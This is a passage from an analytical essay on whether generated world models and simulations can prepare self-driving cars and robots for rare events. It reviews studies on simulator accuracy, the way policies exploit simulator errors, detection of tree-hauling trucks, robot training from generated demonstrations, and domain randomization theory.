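| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |

Every model gets worse with time, as expected, since each new frame depends on earlier predictions. The test conditions were also favourable, because the models had trained on 1,779 recordings of the same robot doing the same four tasks. In the first 30 seconds, GE-Sim 2.0's overall lead over the next-best model was 19.9 points on this robot but only 6.8 on the second, for which the training data resembled the test less closely. No matching recordings exist for a rare event, so predictions of its consequences could well be worse than those in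 the table.

### Why good driving is a poor guide to crashes

Generated videos may turn a missed grasp into a success because the training videos show so few failures. If nearly every training video in which a gripper closes on a fruit ends with the fruit in the air, the model will probably generate that ending even when the gripper misses. Duan and colleagues deliberately included failures in about 20% of the training attempts so that the models would learn what follows from a wrong movement.

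Driving data have the same bias, because most recorded drivers avoid crashing. If drivers in the recordings almost always steer away from barriers, a world model trained on them has few examples of what happens when a driver does not. When an agent keeps going towards a barrier, the model may bend the car's path back onto the road. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) found this problem in earlier driving models, including Vista, which did not follow an instruction to steer off the road.

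To fix this, they added bad driving from CARLA, a hand-built driving simulator. They trained their model, ReSim, on about 4 million short clips from online driving videos, 85,000 clips from a driving dataset and 88,000 clips from CARLA. Some of the CARLA clips came from an agent that chose its steering and speed at random. ReSim learned what real streets look like mainly from the real videos, and what reckless driving leads to mainly from CARLA.

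Yang and colleagues then compared the path in each generated video with the path they had requested, using 540 examples of normal driving. The average discrepancy was 1.89 for Vista, 0.86 for ReSim, and 1.18 for a version of ReSim without the CARLA clips. It was 0.58 for real videos, because the measuring method has errors. So the simulated clips helped, but most of the improvement over Vista came from other changes to the model or its training.

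For dangerous driving, people instead judged which generated videos looked most realistic and best followed the requested path. They preferred ReSim's by a wide margin, which is useful evidence that it obeys the controls. But few people know exactly how a car would slide after a particular mistake, and any faults in CARLA's simulated crashes could carry over into ReSim without looking wrong.

### How people and animals behave

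None of these experiments measured whether generated pedestrians or animals make realistic decisions. *MMGR* includes tests of human movement in sports, with success rates of 33% to 44% for ballet and up to 83% for swimming. Those tests cover how a body moves, which matters for recognising a pedestrian, but a car also needs to predict whether the pedestrian will step back, freeze or run.

Behaviour is harder to check than physics because there is often no single right prediction. If a real pedestrian stepped back, a generated pedestrian who runs forward in the same situation is not necessarily wrong. To find out whether the model makes running too likely, a developer would need recordings of many similar encounters, which may not exist for a rare event. People also react to the car, so a recording of how a pedestrian responded when the car braked late doesn't show what the same person would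 have done had it braked earlier.

Waymo's layout control lets engineers choose how other road users behave, so the simulation relies on the engineer's guess instead of the generator's. One Waymo clip shows an encounter with what the company calls a "friendly elephant". An angry elephant might charge, and a car that had practised only with friendly ones might wait too close to it. Developers can generate both, but they need someone who knows elephants to tell them how each would behave.

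### Checking scenes that nobody has recorded

The main objection to premise 3 is that accuracy is hardest to check in the scenes for which generated worlds are most useful. Developers can check a generated event against recordings of real ones, but they need generated events most when they have no recordings. Good results on ordinary scenes are weak evidence that unrecorded ones are accurate, because the generators that Kang and colleagues tested were almost perfect within their training range and failed outside it.

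One approach is to invent an unfamiliar scene in simulation and then build it for real. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) did this with a two-armed robot at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They trained Veo 2, a general video generator, on robot recordings so that it could predict the views from the robot's four cameras after each movement. They then used an image editor to add something unfamiliar to a photograph of the robot's table, ran a policy in the video generated from that image, and had people judge whether it succeeded. They also put similar objects on a real table and ran the policy there. The study includes more than 1,600 real trials, counting those in familiar scenes.

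The researchers made four kinds of change: they covered the background with a coloured cloth, added small soft toys as distractions, added large ones, or asked the robot to handle an unfamiliar object, such as a pink kitchen brush. For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the simulator predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt performance most, a new background less, and the toys least. The real trials produced the same ranking. The simulator also showed that the policy failed with the brush because it reached for a more familiar banana.

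To measure whether a simulator puts things in the right order, the study uses the mean maximum rank violation,

(1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ|,

where *R* is the real success rate and the maximum covers only the pairs *i*, *j* that the simulator orders wrongly. A harmless swap between two nearly equal conditions thus adds little to the total. The result for the four kinds of change was 0.06, so the worst mistakes in the ordering involved conditions whose real success rates were, on average, only about six percentage points apart. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. With so few conditions to compare, however, that figure could easily have been different with another set of changes.

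The simulator was less good at predicting how often a policy would succeed, and its estimates were too low in both familiar and unfamiliar scenes. This matters little when a developer is choosing the better of two policies, but a great deal when deciding whether a robot is safe enough to use. Generated objects also sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else, and each run lasted only eight seconds. The scenes, such as a soft toy beside a lunch bag, were new to the policy but physically simple. *GigaWorld-1*, which compares more than 324,000 simulated runs with real robot executions, describes what makes a world model reliable for testing policies as still poorly understood.

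Choromanski and colleagues also looked for dangerous behaviour. They generated scenes with hazards and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, keep only those in which the robot needed both the picture and the instruction to act safely. In one simulation, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot did the same things. These examples do not show how many other predicted dangers would prove false. But a developer who uses a simulator to find faults can check each one, so false alarms do much less harm than they would in training.

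Another reply is that a world model could output an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is. These estimates are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions given an 80% chance come true. The model would also need to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The direction a deer will jump may be uncertain because deer are unpredictable, and a good simulator should show it jumping either way. Predictions of how a car behaves in deep water may be uncertain because the model was trained on few examples, and then developers should not rely on the scene at all.

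Researchers are working on such methods, for example in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025). The IROM Lab, a robotics group at Princeton, warns that "a model that's confidently wrong is dangerous" and lists how to measure uncertainty rigorously among its open questions. Calibration does not fully answer the objection, because developers also test calibration against real outcomes. A model may judge its own reliability well on ordinary streets but badly in a flood. Uncertainty estimates could still rule out many bad scenes, even if low uncertainty does not prove that a scene is good.

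Developers can also base a scene on real footage. Waymo can convert a dashcam or phone video into a simulation with camera and lidar data, and says this gives the highest degree of realism because the scene comes from actual footage. This lets developers simulate any rare event that someone has filmed from a suitable viewpoint. In another Waymo example, the simulation follows a real encounter with a wrong-way driver up to a certain point, and the model generates the rest.

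*Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) uses a different kind of anchor, a reconstruction of the street made from recordings. This guides the generator as it fills in what the cameras did not see, and helps to stop buildings and road edges from drifting during a long run. In all these methods, the anchor is most reliable for what the camera recorded. If an engineer adds floodwater to a reconstructed street, the kerbs will be in the right place, but the force of the water on the car will still be a guess. Even real footage of a flood cannot show what would have happened if the driver had gone faster.

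### How a policy can exploit errors

Inaccurate scenes do more harm in training than in testing because a policy can learn to exploit them. A policy's score in simulation is its real-world performance plus the simulator's error. Training raises the total by rewarding an increase in either part equally.

This happens even if the errors are random. Suppose ten versions of a policy are equally good in reality, and the simulator's errors spread their scores around the true value with a standard deviation of five points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the version with the highest score will look about eight points better than it is. With 1,000 versions, the excess rises to about 16 points. Testing more versions therefore makes the highest score less trustworthy.

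Systematic errors are worse because a policy can learn to produce them. A world model might, like the older driving models, tend to show a safe continuation whatever the car does. In that model, a policy that swerves around pedestrians at the last moment will seem as safe as one that brakes early, and it will reach its destination sooner. Training will therefore favour late swerving, which could kill someone on a real road. If people also vanish from the model when they leave the camera's view, the policy may learn to turn away from them instead of waiting.

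Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that a flawed simulator can be better than no guidance but worse than a simple method that requires no simulator. They took 300 difficult driving scenes in which one of two policies succeeded and the other failed. Each policy on its own scored about 47 out of 100. Using Vista's predictions to choose between them raised the score to 59.2, but averaging the two policies' outputs gave 66.8. ReSim's predictions gave 74.1, and always choosing the better policy would have given 94.2. The test did not involve training a policy against Vista, so it does not show exploitation of a simulator's flaws.

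Khose, Zhang and colleagues report that standard measures of video quality miss the errors that determine whether a policy trained on generated video succeeds, so developers may get little warning of them. Shorter practice runs can help. In *WorldOracle*, GE-Sim 2.0's overall score was 86.1 over the first ten seconds but 63.4 over two minutes. Developers can also start each run from a real recording, or require a policy to do well in several simulators with different faults. However, simulators trained on similar videos may share mistakes.

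### Who supplies the correct response?

A policy trained on recordings of human driving learns to copy what the driver did. No driver has responded to a generated event, but people can supply the action to copy by driving through the scene in a simulator or saying what the car should have done. This works when the event calls for a rule they already know. For example, they know that a car should give way to a pedestrian, even one in a dinosaur costume.

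Larger numbers of scenes have to be scored automatically. Yang and colleagues trained a network to score videos from the CARLA simulator, which records mistakes such as collisions and driving much too slowly. They then applied the network to ReSim's more realistic videos and checked that it scored skilled driving higher than randomly chosen paths. Penalizing low speed makes sense in normal traffic, but it could teach a car to drive too fast in a flood, where creeping forward or stopping may be right.

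Developers can instead ask a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, to judge the outcome. Khose and colleagues found that no single model reliably predicted whether a robot had completed its task, and that combining several did not cancel out their biases. *Principia* reports that such models are no better at detecting physical inconsistencies than video generators are at avoiding them. An automatic judge may therefore approve the errors that the policy is learning to exploit. The IROM Lab lists scoring safety among its open problems, partly because it requires examples of "the very failures we hope never happen".

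Sometimes the correct response depends on the part of the scene that is least certain. Whether a car should drive through floodwater depends on the depth and the current, but the generator's pictures may not correspond to any consistent depth. If the generated car gets through safely, a score based on the outcome will reward the attempt, however deep the water would have been. Developers can avoid some of this problem by rewarding responses that would be right across a wide range of possibilities, such as stopping well short of an elephant whether or not it is friendly. But in Waymo's clip of a drive out of a raging fire, stopping could be the most dangerous choice, and the developers would have to know this before they could train the car to keep moving.

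## Practice on a chosen rare event and the real version of it

Premise 4 holds that practising a generated event makes a difference on a real road. It may not, even when the event is accurate and comes with the right response. Researchers have tested the premise with several kinds of event and task, and one of the most striking gains involves trucks that carry whole trees.

### A truck that looks like a tree

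From behind, the load of branches almost hides such a truck, so software trained on ordinary vehicles may not recognise it. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports fewer than five clips of one in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving data. The paper's world model, also called M4World, generates matching views for a car's cameras and lidar. An engineer can specify each object with a 3D box, a category, a reference picture and a written description.

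However, the researchers found that training on general driving data did not guarantee control over objects this rare, so they adapted the model using the few real clips they had. They left the existing network unchanged and trained a small add-on for a few hundred steps. Half the examples came from the rare clips and half from ordinary driving, which kept the model's output close to normal traffic. The adapted model could then place a tree-hauling truck in other streets.

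The researchers generated 500 ten-second clips of these trucks and mixed them with 50,000 real clips. They trained one detector, a network that finds the vehicles around a car and marks their positions, on the mixture and another on the real clips alone. The test set contained 99 labelled boxes around tree-hauling trucks. The detector trained only on real clips found one of the 99, a recall of 1.0%, while the one trained on the mixture found 69, a recall of 69.7%. On the regular test set, mean average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms, was almost unchanged, rising from 66.7% to 66.8%.

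How much this means depends on where the 99 boxes came from, and Cheng and colleagues do not say whether they came from real footage. If they did, some or all may have come from the clips used to adapt the generator, since few others existed. The detector would then have been trained on 500 variations of the same few trucks it was tested on. At ten frames per second, a single ten-second clip could have supplied all 99 boxes.

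Boxes from the same clip also carry less information than boxes from different clips, because a detector that misses a truck in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The effective number of independent boxes is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the total number of boxes, *m* the number per clip and *r* the correlation between boxes in the same clip. Suppose, with invented figures, that the boxes came from four clips and that *r* was 0.5. They would then be worth about eight independent boxes, and the 95% margin of error around 69.7% would be about 33 percentage points instead of nine. Even the bottom of that range is far above 1%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gain. But recall on other tree-hauling trucks could be much lower or higher than 69.7%.

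A handful of real clips was enough for this experiment, but a developer who had none could not have used its method. Cheng and colleagues demonstrate another method that needs no such clips. They edit the first frame of a drive, for example by replacing a bus with a tree-hauling truck, and a version of the model carries the new vehicle through the later frames and the other camera views. They show example videos but do not report whether these improve a detector.

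### From seeing to driving

The test measured whether software detects the truck, which is only loosely related to whether a car would drive safely behind it. A moving car records many frames of the same vehicle. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a detector with 69.7% recall would miss the truck in ten consecutive frames only about once in 150,000 times. But misses probably come in runs, and a truck with an unusual load might go undetected in every frame. Even with a recall of 1%, the car might not hit the truck, because other software could brake for any large object in the lidar data. And a car that recognises the truck still has to leave room for the branches. Cheng and colleagues leave tests with driving policies to future work.

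In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia measured the path a policy would choose. Their dataset had few sharp left turns and few vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. They found 1,000 more clips of such scenes in unlabelled recordings, set 400 aside for testing and added the rest to the training data. They also generated 3,000 clips that kept the road layout and movements of real scenes but changed the weather.

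The policy received nine frames from a front camera and predicted the car's path. The researchers scored it by the average distance between its closest prediction and the path the car actually took over the next five seconds. Adding generated clips equal to 2% of the training set reduced the error by about 11% around vulnerable road users (from 0.774 to 0.692) and by about 7% in left turns (from 1.269 to 1.186). The comparison policy had also trained on the additional real clips, so these reductions are in addition to any gain from those clips.

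This is better evidence than the truck result in one respect, because the test clips were real and separate from the training clips. But the policy never drove, so the test cannot show whether it would recover from a mistake. Left turns and pedestrians are also common in everyday driving, and were scarce here because of how the researchers selected their data.

The same project tested bad weather. For each real clip, the model generated seven versions, including rain, snow, fog and night. The researchers used 2,000 real clips to train a network to find lane markings, either alone or with an equal number of generated clips in each round of training. They scored the network from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and invented markings. Adding the generated clips raised the score on real test clips from 0.458 to 0.506 in rain and from 0.524 to 0.572 in fog.

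### Robots that act in the real world

Robot experiments can test behaviour directly, because a failure such as dropping a spoon does little harm. In *DreamGen*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) adapted a video generator using 2,884 recordings of a humanoid robot picking things up and putting them down. They then gave the generator a photograph and an instruction, such as to water some flowers, and it produced a video of the robot carrying out the instruction. A video contains no motor commands, so a second network estimated which movements would lead from one frame to the next. The researchers then trained a policy to produce those movements when shown the corresponding frames.

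A policy trained only on picking up and putting down objects averaged 11.2% on 14 new tasks, partly because the scoring gave some credit for picking up the right object. Training on 50 generated videos per task raised the average to 43.2%. Scores on individual tasks ranged from 10% for closing a lunchbox to 95% for watering flowers. On 13 tasks in surroundings where the robot had never been recorded, the average rose from zero to 28.5%.

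In DreamGen, the policy learns from generated demonstrations and never acts in a generated world. *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to practice in the usual sense, because an existing robot policy attempts tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions inside a world model. The policy tended to do the same thing every time, so the researchers reworded the instructions or moved the arm to a new starting position. They generated 400 attempts per task, and people picked out 25 to 50 that looked successful. Training on these raised the policy's success rate from 38.7% to 83.4%. These rates were presumably measured on a physical robot, as in other tests in the study, but this is not explicit in the main text.

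A third approach uses as little real data as possible. In *Worlds in One Demo*, Guo, Li and Shi (2026) recorded one human-controlled demonstration of each of five household tasks, such as putting a grocery bag in a fridge. Their system, WANDA, reconstructs the room and the objects in 3D, moves the objects to new places and plans how the robot would reach them. It turned each demonstration into 263 to 740 new ones. A policy trained on the single real demonstration completed no steps of any task. With a policy trained on the generated demonstrations, the real robot completed 54.8% of the steps on average, over ten trials per task.

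WANDA can also use fully generated surroundings. The researchers photographed three other rooms and gave each photograph to Marble, a generator that turns a picture into a 3D world. Policies trained in these worlds made substantial progress on four tasks in the real rooms, while policies trained only on material from the original room made almost none.

*Learning Visual Parkour from Generated Images* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that trained a robot dog without any real images. In the system, called LucidSim, a physics engine computed how the dog moved over simulated hurdles and stairs. An image generator then produced what its camera would see, guided by the shapes in the simulated scene and by written descriptions of different places, weather and lighting. The researchers compared LucidSim with domain randomization, which trains a policy across many randomly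 varied simulations, in this case with varied surface textures, so that reality resembles one more variation. In 80 real trials of chasing objects and crossing obstacles, the LucidSim policy succeeded 71 times and the domain-randomization policy 36 times.

### Dangerous traffic in simulation

These robot tasks involve little danger. *VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a driving policy on deliberate hazards in CARLA, the hand-built driving simulator. The system picks the vehicle closest to the policy's car and assigns it a dangerous manoeuvre, such as braking suddenly, cutting in or making a U-turn. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrites the vehicle's planned path to fit the manoeuvre, and further software makes the path smooth and physically possible. Training alternates between dangerous and normal traffic.

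The policy's crash rate in dangerous traffic averaged 0.34 over three simulated towns, compared with 0.48 for VLM-RL, an earlier training method. The gain was smallest in the town where the policy had trained, so familiarity with the streets does not explain it. However, CAT, a third method that also trains policies against hostile traffic, averaged 0.57. Practice with dangerous traffic evidently does not help automatically, so the choice of dangers or the way a policy learns from them must matter.

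All these tests took place in CARLA. The policy received an overhead map with the road and vehicles already marked, so it did not have to recognise them in camera images. The dangerous vehicles in the tests also appear to follow the same procedure as those in training. The policy may therefore have learned to respond to the behaviour of this particular simulated attacker, and real drivers may behave differently.

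The table sets out the main results. The measures differ too much for anyone to rank the systems by their gains.

| System and study | Generated material | Test | Real test? | Result without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4World, Cheng and colleagues | 500 clips of tree-hauling trucks | Detecting such trucks | Not stated | Recall 1.0% → 69.7% |
| Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, Ren and colleagues | Real scenes in different weather | Predicting a path near vulnerable road users | Yes, on recordings | Error 0.774 → 0.692 |
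| Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, Ren and colleagues | Real scenes in different weather and light | Finding lane markings in rain | Yes, on recordings | Score 0.458 → 0.506 |
| DreamGen, Jang and colleagues | Videos of a robot doing new tasks | 14 new tasks in familiar surroundings | Yes, on a robot | Success 11.2% → 43.2% |
| Ctrl-World, Guo and colleagues | Attempts at unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar objects and instructions | Presumably | Success 38.7% → 83.4% |
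| WANDA, Guo and colleagues | Hundreds of variations on one demonstration | Five household tasks | Yes, on a robot | Steps completed 0% → 54.8% |
| LucidSim, Yu and colleagues | Camera views of simulated terrain | Chasing and climbing | Yes, on a robot | 36 → 71 successes in 80 trials, compared with random textures |
| VILTA, Chen and colleagues | Dangerous manoeuvres by another vehicle | Driving in dangerous traffic | No | Crash rate 0.48 → 0.34, compared with VLM-RL |

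### Looks more than physics

In most of the studies with real tests, the generator supplied the visual appearance, and the physics came from another source. LucidSim used a physics engine. WANDA replayed the moments of contact, such as the grasp on a teapot, from the human demonstration. Cosmos-Drive-Dreams took the positions of roads and vehicles from real drives. The M4World experiment needed physics even less, since a detector only has to recognise the truck.

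Ctrl-World predicts what happens when a robot touches something, but Guo and colleagues found it imprecise about collisions and sliding objects. Their policy improved anyway, probably because it mainly had to learn which object an instruction referred to. A generated video can teach a robot to reach for the glove instead of the box, even if the glove bends the wrong way. The researchers do not expect their model to be accurate enough to make a robot better at carrying out instructions it already follows.

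DreamGen needs more from its generator, which has to produce the robot's movements as well as the scene. The resulting policies can do things the robot never did in its recordings, such as ironing, but they often fail. These tasks are too different from the others for a direct comparison. Still, the evidence for premise 4 is stronger for events that are hard to recognise, such as a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, than for events that call for an unfamiliar physical skill, such as a car losing its grip in floodwater.

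### More data or the right data

Having more training data is unlikely to explain the improvement on trucks. The generated clips made the training set only 1% larger, and another 500 clips of ordinary traffic would hardly have helped the detector find 68 more tree-hauling trucks. But training the detector on the few real clips over and over, as the researchers did when they adapted the generator, might have produced some of the same improvement. They do not report such a comparison, so the experiment does not show how much the variety of the generated clips added.

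In the weather experiments, the world model was worth using, but a much simpler method achieved about half its gain. Ren and colleagues trained the lane detector on real clips altered by Albumentations, a standard software library that imitates rain, fog and darkness by changing pixels. This raised the score in rain to 0.483, just over half the way from 0.458 to 0.506. The proportion was similar in fog.

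The gain also shrank as the amount of real data grew. With half as many generated clips as real ones, the relative gain in fog was 9.4% when the researchers had 2,000 real clips and 2.4% when they had 20,000. They attribute this to saturation and expect more varied prompts to bring further gains. In their general test of path prediction, adding 50,000 generated clips to 100,000 real ones reduced the error to 1.027, and adding 35,000 real ones instead reduced it to 1.026. For ordinary driving, then, generated clips partly replace recordings that a large company could collect anyway. A company could not easily collect recordings of tree-hauling trucks, because even hundreds of thousands of hours of driving yielded fewer than five clips.

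A robot that has never practised a task is also easy to beat, so the more useful comparison is with the practical alternative to generating demonstrations, which is paying someone to record more of them. WANDA's simulated tests include this comparison on three household tasks. Policies trained on 100 demonstrations generated from a single one succeeded 75.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for policies trained on 40 to 60 human demonstrations. The generated demonstrations therefore saved a lot of human work but did not train the robot better than the human ones did.

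WANDA also provides the best evidence that the content of practice matters. When the researchers removed the part of the system that adds small errors in position and teaches the robot to correct them, real-world progress fell from 54.8% to 15.7%. The robot still practised with objects in many places, but it no longer practised recovering from its own drift. This may also matter for rare events on the road, because a car is unlikely to meet one from exactly the position in which it practised.

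LucidSim's comparison is also informative, because the two policies' training differed only in the pictures. But the researchers also tested a third policy, which used a depth camera and so did not depend on colour or texture. It succeeded in 64 of the 80 trials, close to LucidSim's 71. When an agent fails because things look unfamiliar, a different sensor may solve much of the problem without generated pictures.

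### How close the practice came to the test

Some of the gains may also depend on unusually close preparation for the test location. Guo and colleagues tested WANDA in the same three rooms they had photographed to generate its practice worlds. They point out that the robot still had to cope with considerable differences in shape and appearance between the generated rooms and the real ones. Jang and colleagues likewise photographed the new surroundings to give their video generator a starting picture. Both methods are useful for preparing a robot to work in a known place, such as a particular kitchen, but nobody can photograph the scene of a rare accident beforehand.

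The driving studies vary on this point. Ren and colleagues kept their test clips separate, but drew training and test data from the same sources. The pedestrians in their test are new, but were filmed by the same kind of car with the same cameras. The truck experiment may not meet even that standard. To check whether its detector can recognize a new truck, the researchers could adapt the generator to clips of one truck and test the detector on another, filmed on a different road. If recall stayed near 70%, the detector would have learned something about tree-hauling trucks in general.

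Even a strict test of this kind would cover only the event the developers chose. It would not show whether a detector trained on trees also recognises a truck under a huge pile of hay. Premise 5 covers that question and requires tests on events kept out of training.

### The cost to ordinary performance

Practice on rare events could make an agent worse at common ones, either because it learns false details from the generator or because it learns to treat ordinary situations as dangerous. The reported declines in performance are mostly small. In the truck experiment, general detection did not get worse. When Ren and colleagues added their clips of left turns and vulnerable road users, the average error in general driving rose only from 0.920 to 0.923.

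However, both experiments used small amounts of generated data, and larger amounts did not always help. Nvidia's researchers trained a network to detect vehicles in 3D on Waymo's public dataset. Adding half as many generated clips as real ones raised its main detection score from 0.446 to 0.459, but adding equal numbers lowered it to 0.439. On Nvidia's own front-camera data, equal numbers worked better than half, so the amount that can be added without harm seems to depend on the dataset. Results for generated lidar data were also mixed. With 1,000 real clips, it raised the detection score for buses from 0.155 to 0.181 but lowered the score for cars from 0.371 to 0.366.

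Practice on dangerous events may make a driving policy too cautious. In normal simulated traffic, the VILTA policy crashed slightly less often than the one trained with VLM-RL, at an average rate of 0.21 against 0.25, but it also drove about 5% more slowly. That would be a reasonable trade-off for fewer crashes, but the two methods may differ in more than their exposure to danger, so the cause of the lower speed is uncertain.

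At 500 clips each, 1,000 kinds of event would require 500,000 generated clips, ten times the number of real clips in the truck experiment. To keep the generated clips from far outnumbering the real ones, developers would have to use far fewer per event or collect much more ordinary data. Computing time would be a smaller obstacle. At a reduced resolution, the fast version of M4World generates 2.3 frames per second for six cameras and a lidar on eight graphics processors, so the 500 clips for one event would take about six hours. No experiment described here tests how an agent performs after practice on hundreds of separate hazards.

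### Why the tests avoid real hazards

Premise 4, like the accuracy of generated scenes, is easiest to test on common events, where developers need it least. Nvidia's researchers could test their lane detector on 2,800 real clips with varied weather because rain and fog are common. A developer with that many recordings of tree-hauling trucks could train on some of them rather than on generated scenes. When there are too few real examples for a test, developers may be tempted to use a simulator instead.

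Robot researchers avoid this problem by choosing tasks that are new to the robot but ordinary for people. They can repeat such a task as often as they like and see at once whether the robot succeeded. These results support the idea that generated practice can change what a machine does in the real world. They are less informative about hazards, because a robot that has never ironed a shirt has to learn a new skill, while a car that fails to slow down behind a tree-hauling truck can already brake and only has to recognise that it should.

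The car's task is easier in that respect, but the car has to succeed almost every time, often within a second or two, and it can't try again. A 43% success rate is a promising start for a robot learning to iron but would be unacceptable for a car learning to stop for a child.

Developers could test more hazards by staging them, as the Google DeepMind researchers did with props for their two-armed robot. A truck loaded with trees would not be difficult to stage, though an elephant would be. Filming several trucks for a few days, on different roads and in different weather, would provide a much better test than 99 boxes of unknown origin. Developers could also use the same trucks on a test track, with a safety driver, to check whether a car that has practised on generated trucks keeps its distance from real ones.

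## Varied practice and physical conditions that were never simulated

A car that keeps its distance from a staged tree-hauling truck has handled an event its developers listed. According to Premise 5, practice also helps with events nobody listed. The best evidence for this involves unfamiliar physics. For example, a robot that had practised only on hard simulated ground walked through real mud.

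Varied practice should work better for new physical conditions than for other new events, for two reasons. First, many physical conditions differ only by degree, so an icy road is new mainly because it has less grip than the roads a car trained on. Second, when a wheel slips or a foot sinks, the agent's sensors register the change almost at once, whatever the cause.

### Stopping on ice

If a car brakes as hard as the road surface allows, its stopping distance is

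*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*),

where *v* is its speed, *μ* the friction between tyres and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 10 m/s (36 km/h), the car needs 7.3 metres if the friction is 0.7, as on dry asphalt. It needs 17 metres at 0.3, which is typical of packed snow, and 51 metres at 0.1, which is typical of ice.

Suppose an agent practises in simulators with friction between 0.3 and 1.0. It can avoid every crash by always braking 17 metres before an obstacle. On ice, if it braked at the same distance, it would hit the obstacle at 8.2 m/s, with most of its speed left. More practice in the same friction range would not correct the habit, because braking at 17 metres always works there.

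A second agent might learn to estimate friction from how the car responds to the brakes, and use that to work out the stopping distance. For this agent, ice is another friction value in a relation it has already learned. It could slow to 5.8 m/s, a speed at which 17 metres is enough to stop even on ice. But it would have to test the brakes early, and hard enough to make the wheels begin to slip.

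A neural network could also learn something in between. Stopping distance rises more and more steeply as friction falls. An agent that learned the curve down to a friction of 0.3 and then extended it in a straight line would predict a stopping distance of 28 metres on ice, and would hit the obstacle at 6.7 m/s. In training, it would do exactly as well as an agent that had learned the true relation. To tell them apart, developers would have to hold back part of the range, for example by training only on friction above 0.5 and testing below it.

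### Averages, worst cases and memory

Domain randomization is the standard way to train across such a range. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) randomized appearance. They trained a network on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Developers can randomize physics in the same way by drawing new values for friction, weight and other properties before each practice run.

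Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, put this into mathematical form. Let *V*(*π*, *m*) be the total reward that policy *π* can expect in world *m*, and let *ν* be the distribution from which the program draws worlds. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the highest average,

max over *π* of E[*V*(*π*, *m*)], with *m* drawn from *ν*.

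The agent has to act without being told which world it is in.

A good average can hide failures. If the program draws friction evenly between 0.3 and 1.0, an agent that always brakes at 10 metres will stop in time in about 70% of runs. Training could settle on this policy if the reward for saving time were large enough compared with the penalty for crashing. Developers who care about the worst case can instead look for the policy that minimises

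max over *m* of [*V*\*(*m*) − *V*(*π*, *m*)],

where *V*\*(*m*) is the best result any policy could achieve in world *m*. The difference in brackets is the policy's gap in that world. This version protects against neglect of the slipperiest worlds in the family, but not against roads that are more slippery still.

A short argument connects the two versions. Suppose there are *N* equally likely worlds and some policy has a gap of at most *C* in each. The policy with the best average then has an average gap of at most *C* too. Since a gap cannot be negative, its gap in any one world is at most *N* × *C*, which it could reach only if its gap were zero in all the others. The guarantee therefore gets weaker as *N* grows. With a continuous range of worlds, it depends on how often the program draws one close to reality. If developers add so much irrelevant variety that this happens once in 1,000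 draws instead of once in 10, the guarantee becomes about 100 times weaker. Actual performance may be much better than the guarantee, but the argument is a reason to doubt that limitless variety always helps.

An agent that remembers what has happened during a run can work out which world it is in and adjust, as the second braking agent does. Chen and colleagues prove that with memory, the total gap over *H* steps grows roughly with the square root of *H*, even in families whose worlds are hard to tell apart. The square root of 10,000 is only 100, so the average loss per step becomes small in a long run. Without memory, the agent has to use the same compromise in every world, so in the worst case the gap grows in proportion to *H*.

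Two assumptions limit how far this result applies to rare events. The real world must belong to the simulated family, so a family whose friction values stop at 0.3 does not cover ice with a friction of 0.1. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other within a limited time. A robot arm can return to its starting position after a mistake, but a crashed car cannot. Without this second assumption, Chen and colleagues show that the gap can again grow in proportion to *H*, even for an agent with memory.

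### What an agent must know to cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024) conclude in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes well with many changes in its surroundings must have learned a causal model. Such a model represents how variables influence one another, so it can predict what will happen if something changes one of them. For example, wet roads and open umbrellas tend to occur together, but only the wet road affects a car's stopping distance.

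Richens and Everitt consider an agent whose expected reward stays within a small amount, δ, of the best possible under a large set of changes. In these changes, any relevant variable may take a fixed value or shift to a new one, either for certain or with some probability. They prove that in almost all tasks of the type they study, the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its surroundings. When δ is small, the model's errors are at most proportional to it. If the agent always decides perfectly, the model is exact.

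The proof relies on the points at which the agent changes its decision. For example, a researcher could tell an agent that a road will be icy with probability *p* and ask whether it would drive or wait. If it switches from driving to waiting when *p* reaches 20%, the switch shows how it weighs the likely outcomes on ice against those on a dry road. Enough of these switching points, for enough different changes, determine how the variables are connected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well under such changes.

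For premise 5, this means that an agent cannot cope with every change in friction through a fixed habit such as the 17-metre margin. But the theorem does not show that varied practice will give the agent the knowledge it needs. Richens and Everitt point out that rewarding an agent for coping with many situations gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but that it cannot learn one if its training data fit several different models. For instance, if drivers in recordings always slow down on wet roads, the recordings may not show what happens when a driver doesn't. An agent that practises can find out by braking late on a wet road, but if it practises in a learned world model, it finds out only what that model predicts.

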